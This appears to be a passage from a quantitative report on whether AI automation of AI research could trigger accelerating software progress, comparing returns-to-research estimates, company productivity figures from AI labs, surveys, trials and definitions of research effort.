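Tadepalli calibrates the model on the growth of human staff, but in the forecast staff are fixed and effort grows only through AI. This is valid if AI did little of the research in the historical period, as he assumes, and if a researcher-equivalent of AI work contributes as much as a person. If AI assistance added just 0.06 log points a year to the growth of effort over that period, the efficiency returns would fall from 1.07 to one. Measurements of the speed-up from AI are disputed, so it is unclear whether companies had already gained that much.

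In Tadepalli's model, the level of technology also determines the task shares, whereas in practice companies choose which tasks to automate. Cunningham and colleagues suggest modelling that choice because it affects how strongly research effort responds to better AI. If an AI becomes better than any human at choosing research directions, Tadepalli's model counts it only as more efficient at that task. The model therefore cannot represent the kind of explosion that the AI Futures Project considers most likely, in which AI's research taste keeps improving far beyond the human range.

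The model also omits experiment compute, so its AI researchers never have to wait for chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli considers an alternative measure of past effort that weights experiment compute at 0.67 and staff at 0.33. On that measure, effort grew by 1.15 log points a year, which he uses as the top of his range, and the efficiency returns are 0.80. But if experiment compute counts as an input in the past, it should also count in the forecast, where it no longer grows. With an elasticity of one between labour and experiments, effort would then rise only as A^0.33, and η × r would be 0.33 × 0.80, or 0.26. Tadepalli acknowledges the omission and presents the model as a theory of what AI labour can contribute. He leaves open whether a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

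## What company records show about automated labour

Models of automated labour (N) depend on how much research AI companies' systems already do, which only the companies can report. Several companies published figures in 2026, but these measure lines of code, unsupervised work, computing power or employees' impressions rather than researcher-equivalents. Converting them to researcher-equivalents can change the answer several-fold.

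### Code, unsupervised work and compute

By May 2026, Anthropic's AI system Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its codebase, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. Before the coding agent Claude Code appeared in February 2025, the share was in the low single digits.

Engineers direct Claude and review its work, so they contribute to the 80 percent of code credited to it, and that share doesn't imply four units of AI labour for every unit of human labour. In the second quarter of 2026 the typical engineer also merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. If people wrote a fifth of that, each still produced 1.6 times as much code as before, and AI added to human code instead of replacing it. The share also becomes harder to interpret as it rises, because small increases then produce large changes in the ratio of AI code to human code.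 An increase from 80 to 96 percent takes that ratio from 4 to 24.

The share of work that AI does unsupervised is closer to the task shares in Tadepalli's model. Chan and colleagues take their figures from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. AI completed 1 percent of the company's R&D work with only high-level human supervision in March 2026, and 26 percent by August. If the task share in Tadepalli's model were 26 percent, unlimited AI labour could multiply research labour by at most 2.2 with an elasticity of 0.61, and by at most 1.35 with an elasticity of zero.

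However, AI's share of today's work can overstate how much of researchers' earlier work it has automated. Suppose researchers still do their original 100 units of work and AI adds 35 units of new work. AI's share is then 35/135, or 26 percent, although it has automated none of the original tasks. Anthropic's staff use Claude for some work that would not otherwise have happened. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes to a class of software errors, and the supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years. The fixes count as four researcher-years only if the company would have been willing to pay someone for four years to make them.

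Forecasts based on such shares have the same problem. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027. A forecast of research effort based on this extrapolation would depend on how much of Claude's work replaces work people did before.

The 100-fold rise in the share of OpenAI's research compute used for coding inference is instead a change in an input. The share must have started at 1 percent or less, since it cannot exceed 100 percent, but its final level is unknown. If the amount of inference also grew 100-fold, it would add about 0.02 log points to a spend-weighted index of research effort if it ended at 1 percent of research spending. It would add about 1.2 if it ended at 50 percent, before subtracting the effect of any decline in other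 uses.

Other statements describe only how widely staff use AI. Chan and colleagues quote Google as saying that AI plays some part in almost all coding, technical design and research ideation, and OpenAI as saying that practically every part of the company uses it. These descriptions fit both a researcher who asks AI one question a day and one who delegates whole projects to it.

### From eight times the code to 2.8 times the output

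In a note for METR, Kwa calculates what an eightfold rise in code implies for a researcher's total output. He divides research into coding and everything else, such as thinking, writing and talking to colleagues. With an elasticity of substitution of one between the two, the gain in output is

U = M^b

where M is the growth in code, b is the share of time that researchers spent coding before AI, and other work stays constant. Kwa sets b to one half, roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable. Output then rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. The result is sensitive to b. At 30 percent the same code gives a gain of 1.9, and at 70 percent it gives 4.3.

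It is much less sensitive to how well code can substitute for other work. The growth in code depends both on how much AI speeds up an hour of coding and on how many hours researchers choose to spend on it. If g is the speed-up per hour and σ the elasticity of substitution, then

U = [b × g^(σ−1) + (1−b)]^(1/(σ−1)), and M = g^σ / U^(σ−1)

Setting M to 8 and b to one half gives these results:

| σ between code and other work | Speed-up per hour of coding | Share of time on coding afterwards | Gain in total output |
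|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 | 3.5% | 2.56 |
| 0.5 | 23 | 17% | 2.75 |
| 1 | 8 | 50% | 2.83 |
| 2 | 4.8 | 83% | 2.91 |
| 3 | 4.2 | 95% | 3.07 |

If code is a poor substitute for other work, researchers shift their time to the other work, so code can rise eightfold only if AI makes coding extremely fast, which frees up many hours. If code is a good substitute, researchers code nearly all day, and a modest speed-up is enough. These two effects almost cancel at an eightfold increase. The elasticity of substitution can't be zero here, because even infinitely fast coding would at most double the other work, and useful code could rise only as much.

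These estimates assume that the new lines are as valuable as the old ones. When Kwa instead assumes that AI speeds up routine code much more than important code, the gain falls to between 2.3 and 2.7. AI may also write longer code for the same function. In METR's 2025 trial with open-source developers, contributions from the ten who supplied a comparison were 1.2 to 2.6 times as long when they could use AI. Dividing Anthropic's eightfold increase by the central estimate of 1.83 gives 4.4, which lowers the gain in output to about two.

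Some of the new code may have little value. Kwa mentions colleagues at METR who had AI build a diagram of a project's dependencies, or redo all of its statistics for a single check. Researchers may also write more code because it has become fun. But Kwa's calculation assumes no speed-up outside coding, and a speed-up of 1.3 times in other work would raise the result from 2.83 to 3.22. He settles on about 2.5, but says this is his own opinion and that others at METR disagree.

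### From a researcher's output to research effort

Kwa's figure of 2.83 measures how much faster a researcher works, whereas N counts additional researchers. With Forethought's exponent of 0.6 for duplicated work, a team working 2.83 times as fast is equivalent to one 2.83^(1/0.6), or 5.7, times as large. Automated labour would then be 4.7 times human labour, rather than 1.83 times.

Research also needs compute, so overall progress speeds up less than researchers do, though how much less is disputed. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research has suggested that progress rises with labour to the power 0.55 and compute to the power 0.45. In Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, he guesses directly that labour would have to become about five times as fast for progress to double. Anthropic had claimed that doubling progress would take roughly ten times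 the speed-up it observed. Greenblatt reads this as about a 40-fold speed-up, which he considers far too high. The table converts each view into an exponent and applies it to Kwa's 2.83.

| View | Labour speed-up that doubles progress | Implied exponent on labour | Effect on progress of a 2.83-fold labour speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greenblatt's exponents | 3.5 | 0.55 | 1.8 |
| Greenblatt's direct guess | 5 | 0.43 | 1.6 |
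| Anthropic's claim | about 40 | 0.19 | 1.2 |

The same record of code is therefore consistent with anything from a slight acceleration in progress to a near-doubling. This also explains how Anthropic could report in April 2026 that its progress was well short of doubling while its engineers produced several times as much code.

### Surveys and trials err in opposite directions

Researchers can avoid the conversion from code by using surveys to ask people about their work as a whole. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, including 87 software engineers and 71 researchers. Cunningham and colleagues put the respondents' self-reported gain at 1.4 to 2 times. In a March poll of 130 people on Anthropic's research teams, the median respondent reported about four times as much output with the model Mythos Preview as without any AI. Anthropic expects the true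 gain was somewhat lower.

METR asked how much more value people created with AI, because asking about speed can exaggerate the benefit. Suppose a researcher using AI takes one hour to build a data dashboard that would have taken 20 hours by hand. The task went 20 times as fast, but if the dashboard is worth only two hours of the researcher's usual work, the researcher created only twice as much value as usual in that hour. Anthropic also tried to avoid this problem by asking about projects that staff would have worked on anyway. The remaining gap between the surveys may come from better models, different jobs or greater enthusiasm, and the published medians are not enough to separate these causes.

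People also judge their own speed poorly. Developers in METR's 2025 trial thought AI had made them about 20 percent faster, when it had made them about 20 percent slower. In its review of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) judged the staff survey to be weak evidence because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people have difficulty judging their own speed.

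Randomised trials should be more accurate than surveys, but they are now harder to run well because developers resist working without AI. METR (2026) paid developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, with half of those tasks done without AI. More developers declined to take part than before, and 30 to 50 percent of those surveyed said they held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. The trial therefore missed the people and tasks for which AI probably helps most, so its estimate will be too low. Surveys are more likely to overestimate the gain, so the two methods may loosely bracket the true figure.

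### What agents achieve alone

Some of Anthropic's records measure what Claude does without human help. In one standard test, the company gives Claude code that trains a small model and asks for the fastest version that still passes the same checks. In April 2026, Mythos Preview made the code about 52 times as fast. A skilled human needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. If every further fourfold gain took equally long, a person would need 11 to 23 hours to match the AI's result. But later gains are usually harder to find, and a person might never reach 52 times, in which case the result would have no equivalent in human hours.

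In another project, Claude agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 percent of the gap between the worst and best possible scores in about a week. The agents closed 97 percent in 800 combined hours, using about $18,000 of compute, or roughly $22 an hour, which is far below a researcher's pay. But people chose the problem and how to score it, and the agents' method did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

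Such results give little indication of what the next $18,000 would buy. Cunningham and colleagues warn that the returns to autonomous work on algorithms may fall quickly, which they say has been widely observed informally. If returns fall faster for agents than for people, an agent's worth in researcher-equivalents depends on how much the company spends, and an exchange rate measured on a small project would overstate N in a large one. They would like returns to be measured at several levels of spending on agents, on people and on the two working together.

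### Working backwards from faster progress

Researchers can also infer automated labour from its effect on the pace of research. METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and interviewed about 15 employees, and from this it estimated that the company's pace had doubled, according to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026). It tentatively attributed 80 percent of the acceleration to AI. The estimated acceleration ranges from a factor of 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Most of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

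Measured on a logarithmic scale, 80 percent of a doubling is a 1.74-fold speed-up (2^0.8). With Greenblatt's exponent of 0.55, labour must have become 2.7 times as productive to cause that speed-up, which is close to Kwa's estimate from lines of code.

But that calculation assumes that experiment compute stayed on its previous trend. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong incentive to give them proportionally more compute. If Anthropic did so, labour and compute each needed to rise only 1.74-fold above trend, and the implied gain in labour productivity falls from 170 percent to 74 percent. Labour then accounts for 55 percent of their joint effect, or 44 percent of the whole acceleration, which agrees with Tadepalli's estimate of less than half.

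Whether faster progress is attributed to automation or compute matters under Anthropic's safety policy. According to Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy defines dramatic acceleration as progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and the cause must plausibly be automation rather than extra compute or other inputs. Cotra believes Anthropic has crossed this threshold, but the case is weaker if compute explains half of the acceleration.

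A more basic problem with working backwards in a takeoff model is that it makes the estimate of r largely circular. If a modeller uses an assumed exponent to infer effort growth from faster progress, and then uses that growth to calculate r, the result mostly reflects the assumed exponent. Estimating r requires a measure of automated labour that does not depend on the progress it is meant to explain.

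### The 15 percent threshold

Cunningham and colleagues avoid estimating N and ask how much better AI would have to make research for progress to sustain its own acceleration. They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Their condition is

r × a × b > 1

Here a is the number of index points gained per log point of software efficiency, and b is the number of log points by which research effort rises per index point. Their product, a × b, is the η of earlier sections.

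Cunningham and colleagues use their own estimate of 1 for r. The value of a is 6.5, from the slope of the index against the logarithm of training compute across models. Using that slope for software assumes that better algorithms raise capability in the same way as more compute, which the experiments by Gundlach and colleagues call into question. With these values, the condition requires b to exceed 1/6.5, or 0.154, which Cunningham and colleagues give as 15 percent more research effort per point. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so to meet the condition, switching from 4.7 to 4.8 would have to raise Anthropic's research effort by about 15 percent.

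For comparison, they take the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and Opus 4.8. They assume that AI gave researchers no benefit at the start and a fourfold gain at the end, as in Anthropic's poll. That gives

b = ln 4 / 16 = 0.087

or about 9 percent a point. Reaching the threshold over the same 16 points would have taken a gain of nearly 12-fold. Chan and colleagues also conclude that productivity gains have not yet reached the threshold, but they cite this calculation for it, so their agreement is not separate evidence.

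The calculation is rough. The fourfold figure came from users of Mythos Preview, while the 16 points describe Opus 4.8. The result also changes with assumptions that the records cannot settle:

| Assumption | b | r × a × b |
|---|---|---|
| Original calculation | 0.087 | 0.56 |
| The fourfold gain applies only to labour, with a weight of 0.33 in effort | 0.029 | 0.19 |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 points | 0.173 | 1.13 |
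| Efficiency grows tenfold a year, so r is 2.1 | 0.087 | 1.18 |

The labour-only row is the most natural reading of a survey about people's output, and in that row Anthropic is far below the threshold. The row with a late gain addresses a concern, shared by Cunningham and colleagues, that an average over 16 points hides any recent increase. Anthropic's code per person supports a late gain. According to Kwa, it was 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the following quarter. Even so, applying the labour weight to the late gain brings the product back down to 0.37.

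Spending provides a separate check on b, which Cunningham and colleagues show should equal γ × S_K. Here S_K is inference's share of research spending, and γ is how much one index point adds to the value of a unit of inference compute. Estimates that draw on a 2023 study put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. At 0.3, b would reach the threshold if inference made up 51 percent of research spending, but at 0.15 it would fall just short even if inference took the entire budget.

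By the same formula, b can be 0.087 only if inference has averaged 29 to 58 percent of research spending since early 2025. That is hard to believe, because coding inference at OpenAI used at most 1 percent of research compute when its 100-fold rise began, and Cunningham and colleagues think the share of spending is probably still low. Either the fourfold gain is overstated, the old estimates of γ are too low for current models, or companies were spending much less on inference than its value justified.

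### Indicators that would fix the measure

Chan and colleagues describe companies' voluntary reporting as incomplete and uneven, and note that existing laws either do not cover internal use of AI or do not specify which indicators to report. They want companies to give governments and independent auditors standard reports on how spending is split, what fraction of research contributions AI produces and how fast efficiency is improving. Anthropic has proposed regular figures on how much R&D AI performs, how well people oversee its agents and how the company allocates compute. It also plans to let outside evaluators verify the figures from inside the company.

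AI's share of contributions would be a more useful measure than its share of code, because it leaves out lines that never affected a model. It would still need rules for weighting large and small contributions, and for dividing credit when a person chose the idea and AI carried it out. Using a fixed set of tasks that researchers did before AI would keep new tasks from inflating the figure.

Researchers' time would be easier to record. In Kwa's calculation, the elasticity of substitution between code and other work is 0.5 if researchers spend 17 percent of their time coding, and 2 if they spend 83 percent. Companies could therefore combine a time survey with the existing count of code to estimate how strongly the remaining human work limits research.

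Measuring how research effort responds to model capability requires an experiment. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a randomised trial to measure the benefit of extra capability. The trial could give similar teams the same compute for experiments but models of different strength. If the models were four index points apart, the team with the stronger model would achieve about 85 percent more research effort under the 15 percent threshold, and about 41 percent more under the 9 percent estimate. Nobody would have to work without AI, so the trial would avoid the refusals that spoiled METR's trial.

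## The same figures under each definition

Published estimates of r use different data as well as different definitions of research effort, so comparing them doesn't show how much the definition alone matters. A fairer comparison applies each definition to the same figures. Ho and Whitfill's (2025) figures for leading AI companies work for this because they give separate growth rates for people and compute. Ho and Whitfill used them in a single calculation that combines the two inputs, but they also fit the narrower definitions.

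### Where the figures come from

The figures are meant to describe the period since ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Growth rates are in log points a year.

| Quantity | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Growth of software efficiency | 1.10 (threefold a year) | Estimates of training efficiency for language models |
| Growth of staff | 0.85 (2.3-fold) | OpenAI's staff counts |
| Growth of compute | 1.30 (3.7-fold) | OpenAI's annual spending on compute |
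| Weight on compute | 0.67 | OpenAI's 2024 budget |

The efficiency figure is based mostly on older models, so using it for recent years assumes that software has kept improving at the same rate. Ho and Whitfill think the evidence for a constant rate is weak, and suspect that reasoning models sped up progress.

The compute figure measures spending in dollars, and a dollar buys more computation each year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* estimates this increase at about 1.3-fold a year, or 0.26 log points. Including it would raise compute growth to 1.56 log points a year and lower the r measured by compute from 0.85 to about 0.7. Spending has continued to grow at about the same rate. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, compute spending was growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic in November 2026.

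The weight on compute is the average of two guesses. OpenAI's budget contained $700 million for salaries and $1 billion for research compute, so compute was 59 percent of the two combined. The share rises to about 75 percent when Ho and Whitfill count only research staff, add the staff's equity and include a wider set of R&D costs. Anthropic's 2025 spending is consistent with this range. Epoch AI puts it at about $9.7 billion, including $4.1 billion for R&D compute and $2.7 billion for serving customers. Even if the remaining $2.9 billion had all gone to research staff, compute would have been 59 percent of R&D spending. But the R&D compute figure includes final training runs, which are not research effort.

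### Fixed hardware

The weighted mix grows by 1.15 log points a year (0.67 × 1.30 for compute plus 0.33 × 0.85 for staff). Dividing 1.10 by each growth rate gives an r of 1.29 for staff, 0.85 for compute and 0.96 for the mix.

Suppose AI takes over the research, hardware stays fixed, and AI labour grows in proportion to software efficiency. Effort then rises as A^η, and progress accelerates if η × r exceeds one. The last column of the table shows how much efficiency would improve in five years if it were tripling annually at the start and λ were one. These figures leave out any initial jump in labour.

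| Definition of effort | Measured r | η | η × r | Efficiency after five years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | 1.29 | 1 | 1.29 | Infinite after four years |
| Compute | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 5.5-fold |
| Weighted mix | 0.96 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 9-fold |
| Compute, if experiments get cheaper | 0.85 | 1 | 0.85 | 45-fold |
| Weighted mix, if experiments get cheaper | 0.96 | 1 | 0.96 | 130-fold |

Steady tripling would give about a 240-fold increase. Each doubling of efficiency takes 15 percent less time than the one before if research effort is measured by staff, and 64 percent more if it is measured by the weighted mix.

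The row for the weighted mix is Ho and Whitfill's result. They divide r by three because only a third of effort responds to extra labour. They do the same to their estimates from paper counts, all of which then fall below one. This works if the number of papers tracks all research inputs together. Dividing the staff-based 1.29 by three would give 0.43, which is too high because the 1.29 leaves compute growth out of the denominator.

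The appendix to Whitfill and colleagues' forecast of time horizons draws on the same figures but puts the weight of 0.67 on labour instead. Its r of 0.95 matches the calculation only if that weight is on compute; with the weight on labour, r would be 1.10. The earlier result of 0.64 for progress on fixed hardware was based on that appendix, so it should be about 0.32.

The last two rows assume that better software proportionally reduces the compute that experiments need, an extrapolation of past gains that Forethought defends and others dispute. Under this assumption, η × r for the mix triples from 0.32 to 0.96, close to the threshold. Replacing the mix with a pure headcount then raises it by only about another third.

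The weight on compute has little effect on the measured r but a large effect on the forecast. As the weight rises from 0.59 to 0.75, the range given by Ho and Whitfill, r for the mix falls only from 0.99 to 0.93. On fixed hardware, η × r falls from 0.40 to 0.23, because a higher weight also reduces how much extra labour can contribute.

With newer input figures, the measured r crosses one, but the forecast for the mix does not change. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reported in March that OpenAI planned to expand from about 4,500 staff to about 8,000. If that takes a year, staff grow by 0.58 log points. If compute spending triples and efficiency growth stays the same, r is 1.91 for staff, 1.00 for compute and 1.19 for the mix. On fixed hardware, the mix still gives only 0.39.

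### Two forecasts of efficiency growth

The definitions also give different forecasts from the same figures when research inputs change. The two forecasts here are illustrative calculations, not Ho and Whitfill's predictions. If research effort grows at a steady rate g_R, efficiency growth eventually settles at r × g_R, so each forecast needs only the measured r and a new value of g_R.

In the first forecast, compute growth halves to 0.65 log points a year (1.9-fold), while staff growth continues. In the second, cognitive labour grows tenfold a year (2.30 log points), and experiment compute stays fixed. The long-run rates use unrounded values of r.

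| Forecast and definition | Calculation | Long-run growth (log points) | Growth factor per year | Growth after one year if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slower compute: staff | 1.29 × 0.85 | 1.10 | 3.0 | 1.10 |
| Slower compute: compute | 0.85 × 0.65 | 0.55 | 1.7 | 0.74 |
| Slower compute: mix | 0.96 × (0.67 × 0.65 + 0.33 × 0.85) | 0.68 | 2.0 | 0.84 |
| More labour: staff | 1.29 × 2.30 | 2.98 | 20 | 2.5 |
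| More labour: compute | 0.85 × 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| More labour: mix | 0.96 × 0.33 × 2.30 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0.86 |

Efficiency growth reaches the long-run rates only gradually. When compute growth slows, research effort still rises, but more slowly, and efficiency growth declines as new ideas become harder to find. A smaller λ makes the change slower. In the second forecast, when research effort is measured by staff, efficiency growth reaches 2.5 log points after a year if λ is one, but only 1.8 if λ is 0.4. Even if compute were the only input and stopped growing, efficiency would still be growing by 0.15 log points a year five years later.

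The first forecast differs by a factor of two depending on whether research effort is measured by staff or by compute. The second ranges from no growth to a 20-fold improvement every year, depending on the definition. Under the definition that mixes labour and compute, cognitive labour would have to grow 33-fold every year to sustain the current rate of progress if experiment compute is fixed, so tenfold annual growth would not be enough.

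The second forecast assumes a rate of labour growth. With efficiency improving only about twofold a year under the mix, most of the extra AI workers would have to come from more inference chips or from chips that now serve customers. That supply could be large for a while. Epoch AI estimates that the memory shipped with AI chips through 2027 could simultaneously run 33 to 171 million agents based on leading models. But growth from new chips is not a software-only feedback loop, and it would end when companies could not add chips fast enough.

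### If efficiency grows faster than threefold a year

All of these results assume that software efficiency triples each year, but recent estimates vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of roughly 2-fold to 6-fold, citing a 2024 study. In a February 2026 article for Epoch AI, Anson Ho lists central estimates from 3-fold to 20-fold for progress mostly in initial training. Ho's own best guess for all stages of training is 10-fold, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 50-fold.

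Researchers get these estimates in two main ways. Some pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the minimum training compute needed to reach it falls. Others fit a statistical model that relates capability to compute and time. Both methods require training compute figures, which developers often don't publish, and neither fully captures improvements made after the initial training.

The first method can produce very high numbers. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, from MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, gets its 60-fold figure by subjectively weighting the trends at different capability levels. Ho lists the same work's median as 16-fold. Estimates of catching up can also include gains from distillation, in which developers train a small model on a larger one's output. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 percent of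 a larger model's capabilities with 3 percent of its training compute. Such gains reduce the compute needed to match existing capabilities, but Ho points out that they don't let a developer reach new ones with the same compute.

The next table uses the same input growth as Ho and Whitfill and changes only efficiency growth. Ho calculated the 2.2-fold figure from experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, extrapolated to much larger training runs.

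| Efficiency growth per year | r by staff | r by compute | r by mix | Mix on fixed hardware (η × r) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.2-fold | 0.94 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.23 |
| 3-fold | 1.29 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| 6-fold | 2.11 | 1.38 | 1.56 | 0.51 |
| 10-fold | 2.71 | 1.77 | 2.00 | 0.66 |

Ho writes that correcting efficiency growth from threefold to tenfold should raise estimates of r several-fold. In this calculation it slightly more than doubles them, because r is proportional to the logarithm of the growth factor, and ln 10 is 2.1 times ln 3.

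At any given rate of efficiency growth, r measured by staff is 1.53 times r measured by compute. Raising efficiency growth from threefold to about 5.4-fold a year would increase r by the same factor. Uncertainty about efficiency growth within the range of threefold to tenfold a year can therefore affect r more than the choice of definition does. If efficiency grows more than 3.7-fold a year, r is above one under all three definitions, and progress accelerates provided that the compute needed per experiment falls in proportion to efficiency gains.

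If experiments don't come to need less compute, the forecast depends on the definition throughout that range. Progress accelerates if research effort is measured by staff, fades if it is measured by the mix, and has no feedback if it is measured by compute. The mix would reach the threshold only if efficiency were already growing 33-fold a year. Ho's 50-fold upper bound and MIRI's 60-fold estimate exceed this, while at Ho's twofold lower bound even the staff measure falls below one. Only these extreme values, not the central estimates, would change the result for the staff measure or the mix.

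The definition also has the larger effect on the forecast when labour grows tenfold. Even with tenfold efficiency growth, the mix implies long-run growth of 1.52 log points a year, about half the 2.98 that the staff measure gives with threefold growth.

A higher estimate of efficiency growth may also require counting more inputs. Ho argues that much of the improvement comes from better training data, on which OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars. If the output includes those gains, research effort should include the money spent on data. If that spending grows faster than the other inputs, leaving it out would make r too high.

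Gains that came from larger training runs instead of research also inflate r. Partly for this reason, Ho considers an explosion less likely after examining the evidence, but still gives about a 15 percent chance that software improves by roughly five orders of magnitude in a year.

*Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) offers stronger evidence for a low estimate. Over its sample period, algorithmic improvements shared across the industry raised compute efficiency 7.5-fold, while frontier training compute grew nearly 5,000-fold. Efficiency therefore rose 0.24 log points for each log point of training compute, and r measured by compute would also be 0.24 if experiment compute grew as fast as training compute. This leaves out techniques that individual developers kept to themselves. Differences between developers were as large as 61-fold, so shared progress alone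 probably understates what research achieved.

### Greenblatt's earlier figures

A second set of figures comes from Ryan Greenblatt's earlier, informal sketch of the same question. Greenblatt estimated that efficiency improved three- to fourfold a year across all stages of development, while hardware grew fourfold. The number of employees working on language models roughly tripled each year, but Greenblatt counted this as a doubling because their average quality fell. Discounting for duplicated work reduced that to 1.6-fold growth in labour (2^0.7).

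The weight on compute came from a thought experiment rather than a budget. Greenblatt expected, based on guesses and some poll questions, that researchers would work about 2.5 times more slowly if they lost 90% of their compute, which gives a weight of log10(2.5), or about 0.4. By the same calculation, Ho and Whitfill's weight of 0.67 implies that this loss would slow research by a factor of 4.7.

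The table uses the middle of Greenblatt's range, 3.5-fold, for efficiency.

| | Ho and Whitfill | Greenblatt |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency growth (log points) | 1.10 | 1.25 |
| Labour growth | 0.85 | 0.47 |
| Compute growth | 1.30 | 1.39 |
| Weight on compute | 0.67 | 0.40 |
| r by labour | 1.29 | 2.67 |
| r by compute | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| r by mix | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| Mix on fixed hardware (η × r) | 0.32 | 0.90 |

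Greenblatt first combined the figures incorrectly, then accepted another commenter's correction, which gives the 0.90. With fourfold efficiency growth, the result is 0.99, almost exactly at the threshold.

Most of the gap between 0.32 and 0.90 comes from the weight. Changing only the weight in Ho and Whitfill's data from 0.67 to 0.40 doubles their result from 0.32 to 0.64. Greenblatt's faster efficiency growth raises it to 0.73, and the different growth rates for labour and compute account for the rest. Greenblatt's result is also sensitive to small changes in the thought experiment. It would fall from 0.90 to 0.72 if losing nine tenths of the compute made researchers three times slower instead of 2.5 times.

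The value of r also depends on how labour is defined. With the same efficiency growth, r is 1.14 for the raw number of employees, 1.81 after adjusting for quality and 2.67 after also discounting for duplicated work. The last figure measures labour as if a fixed team worked faster, so a forecast that uses it has to measure AI labour the same way. If better software only provides more copies of the AI, the discount of 0.7 also applies to them, and the result for the mix on fixed hardware falls from 0.90 to 0.63.

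Greenblatt expected better software to do more than increase the number of AI copies. He first guessed that doubling efficiency would multiply the output of AI labour by 2^1.1, which gives 0.99. After a comment by Tom Davidson, he thought an exponent of 2 more likely, which gives 1.80. But Davidson's published estimate equates one doubling of training efficiency with two doublings of copies, not of speed. With the discount for duplicated work, that estimate gives 1.26.
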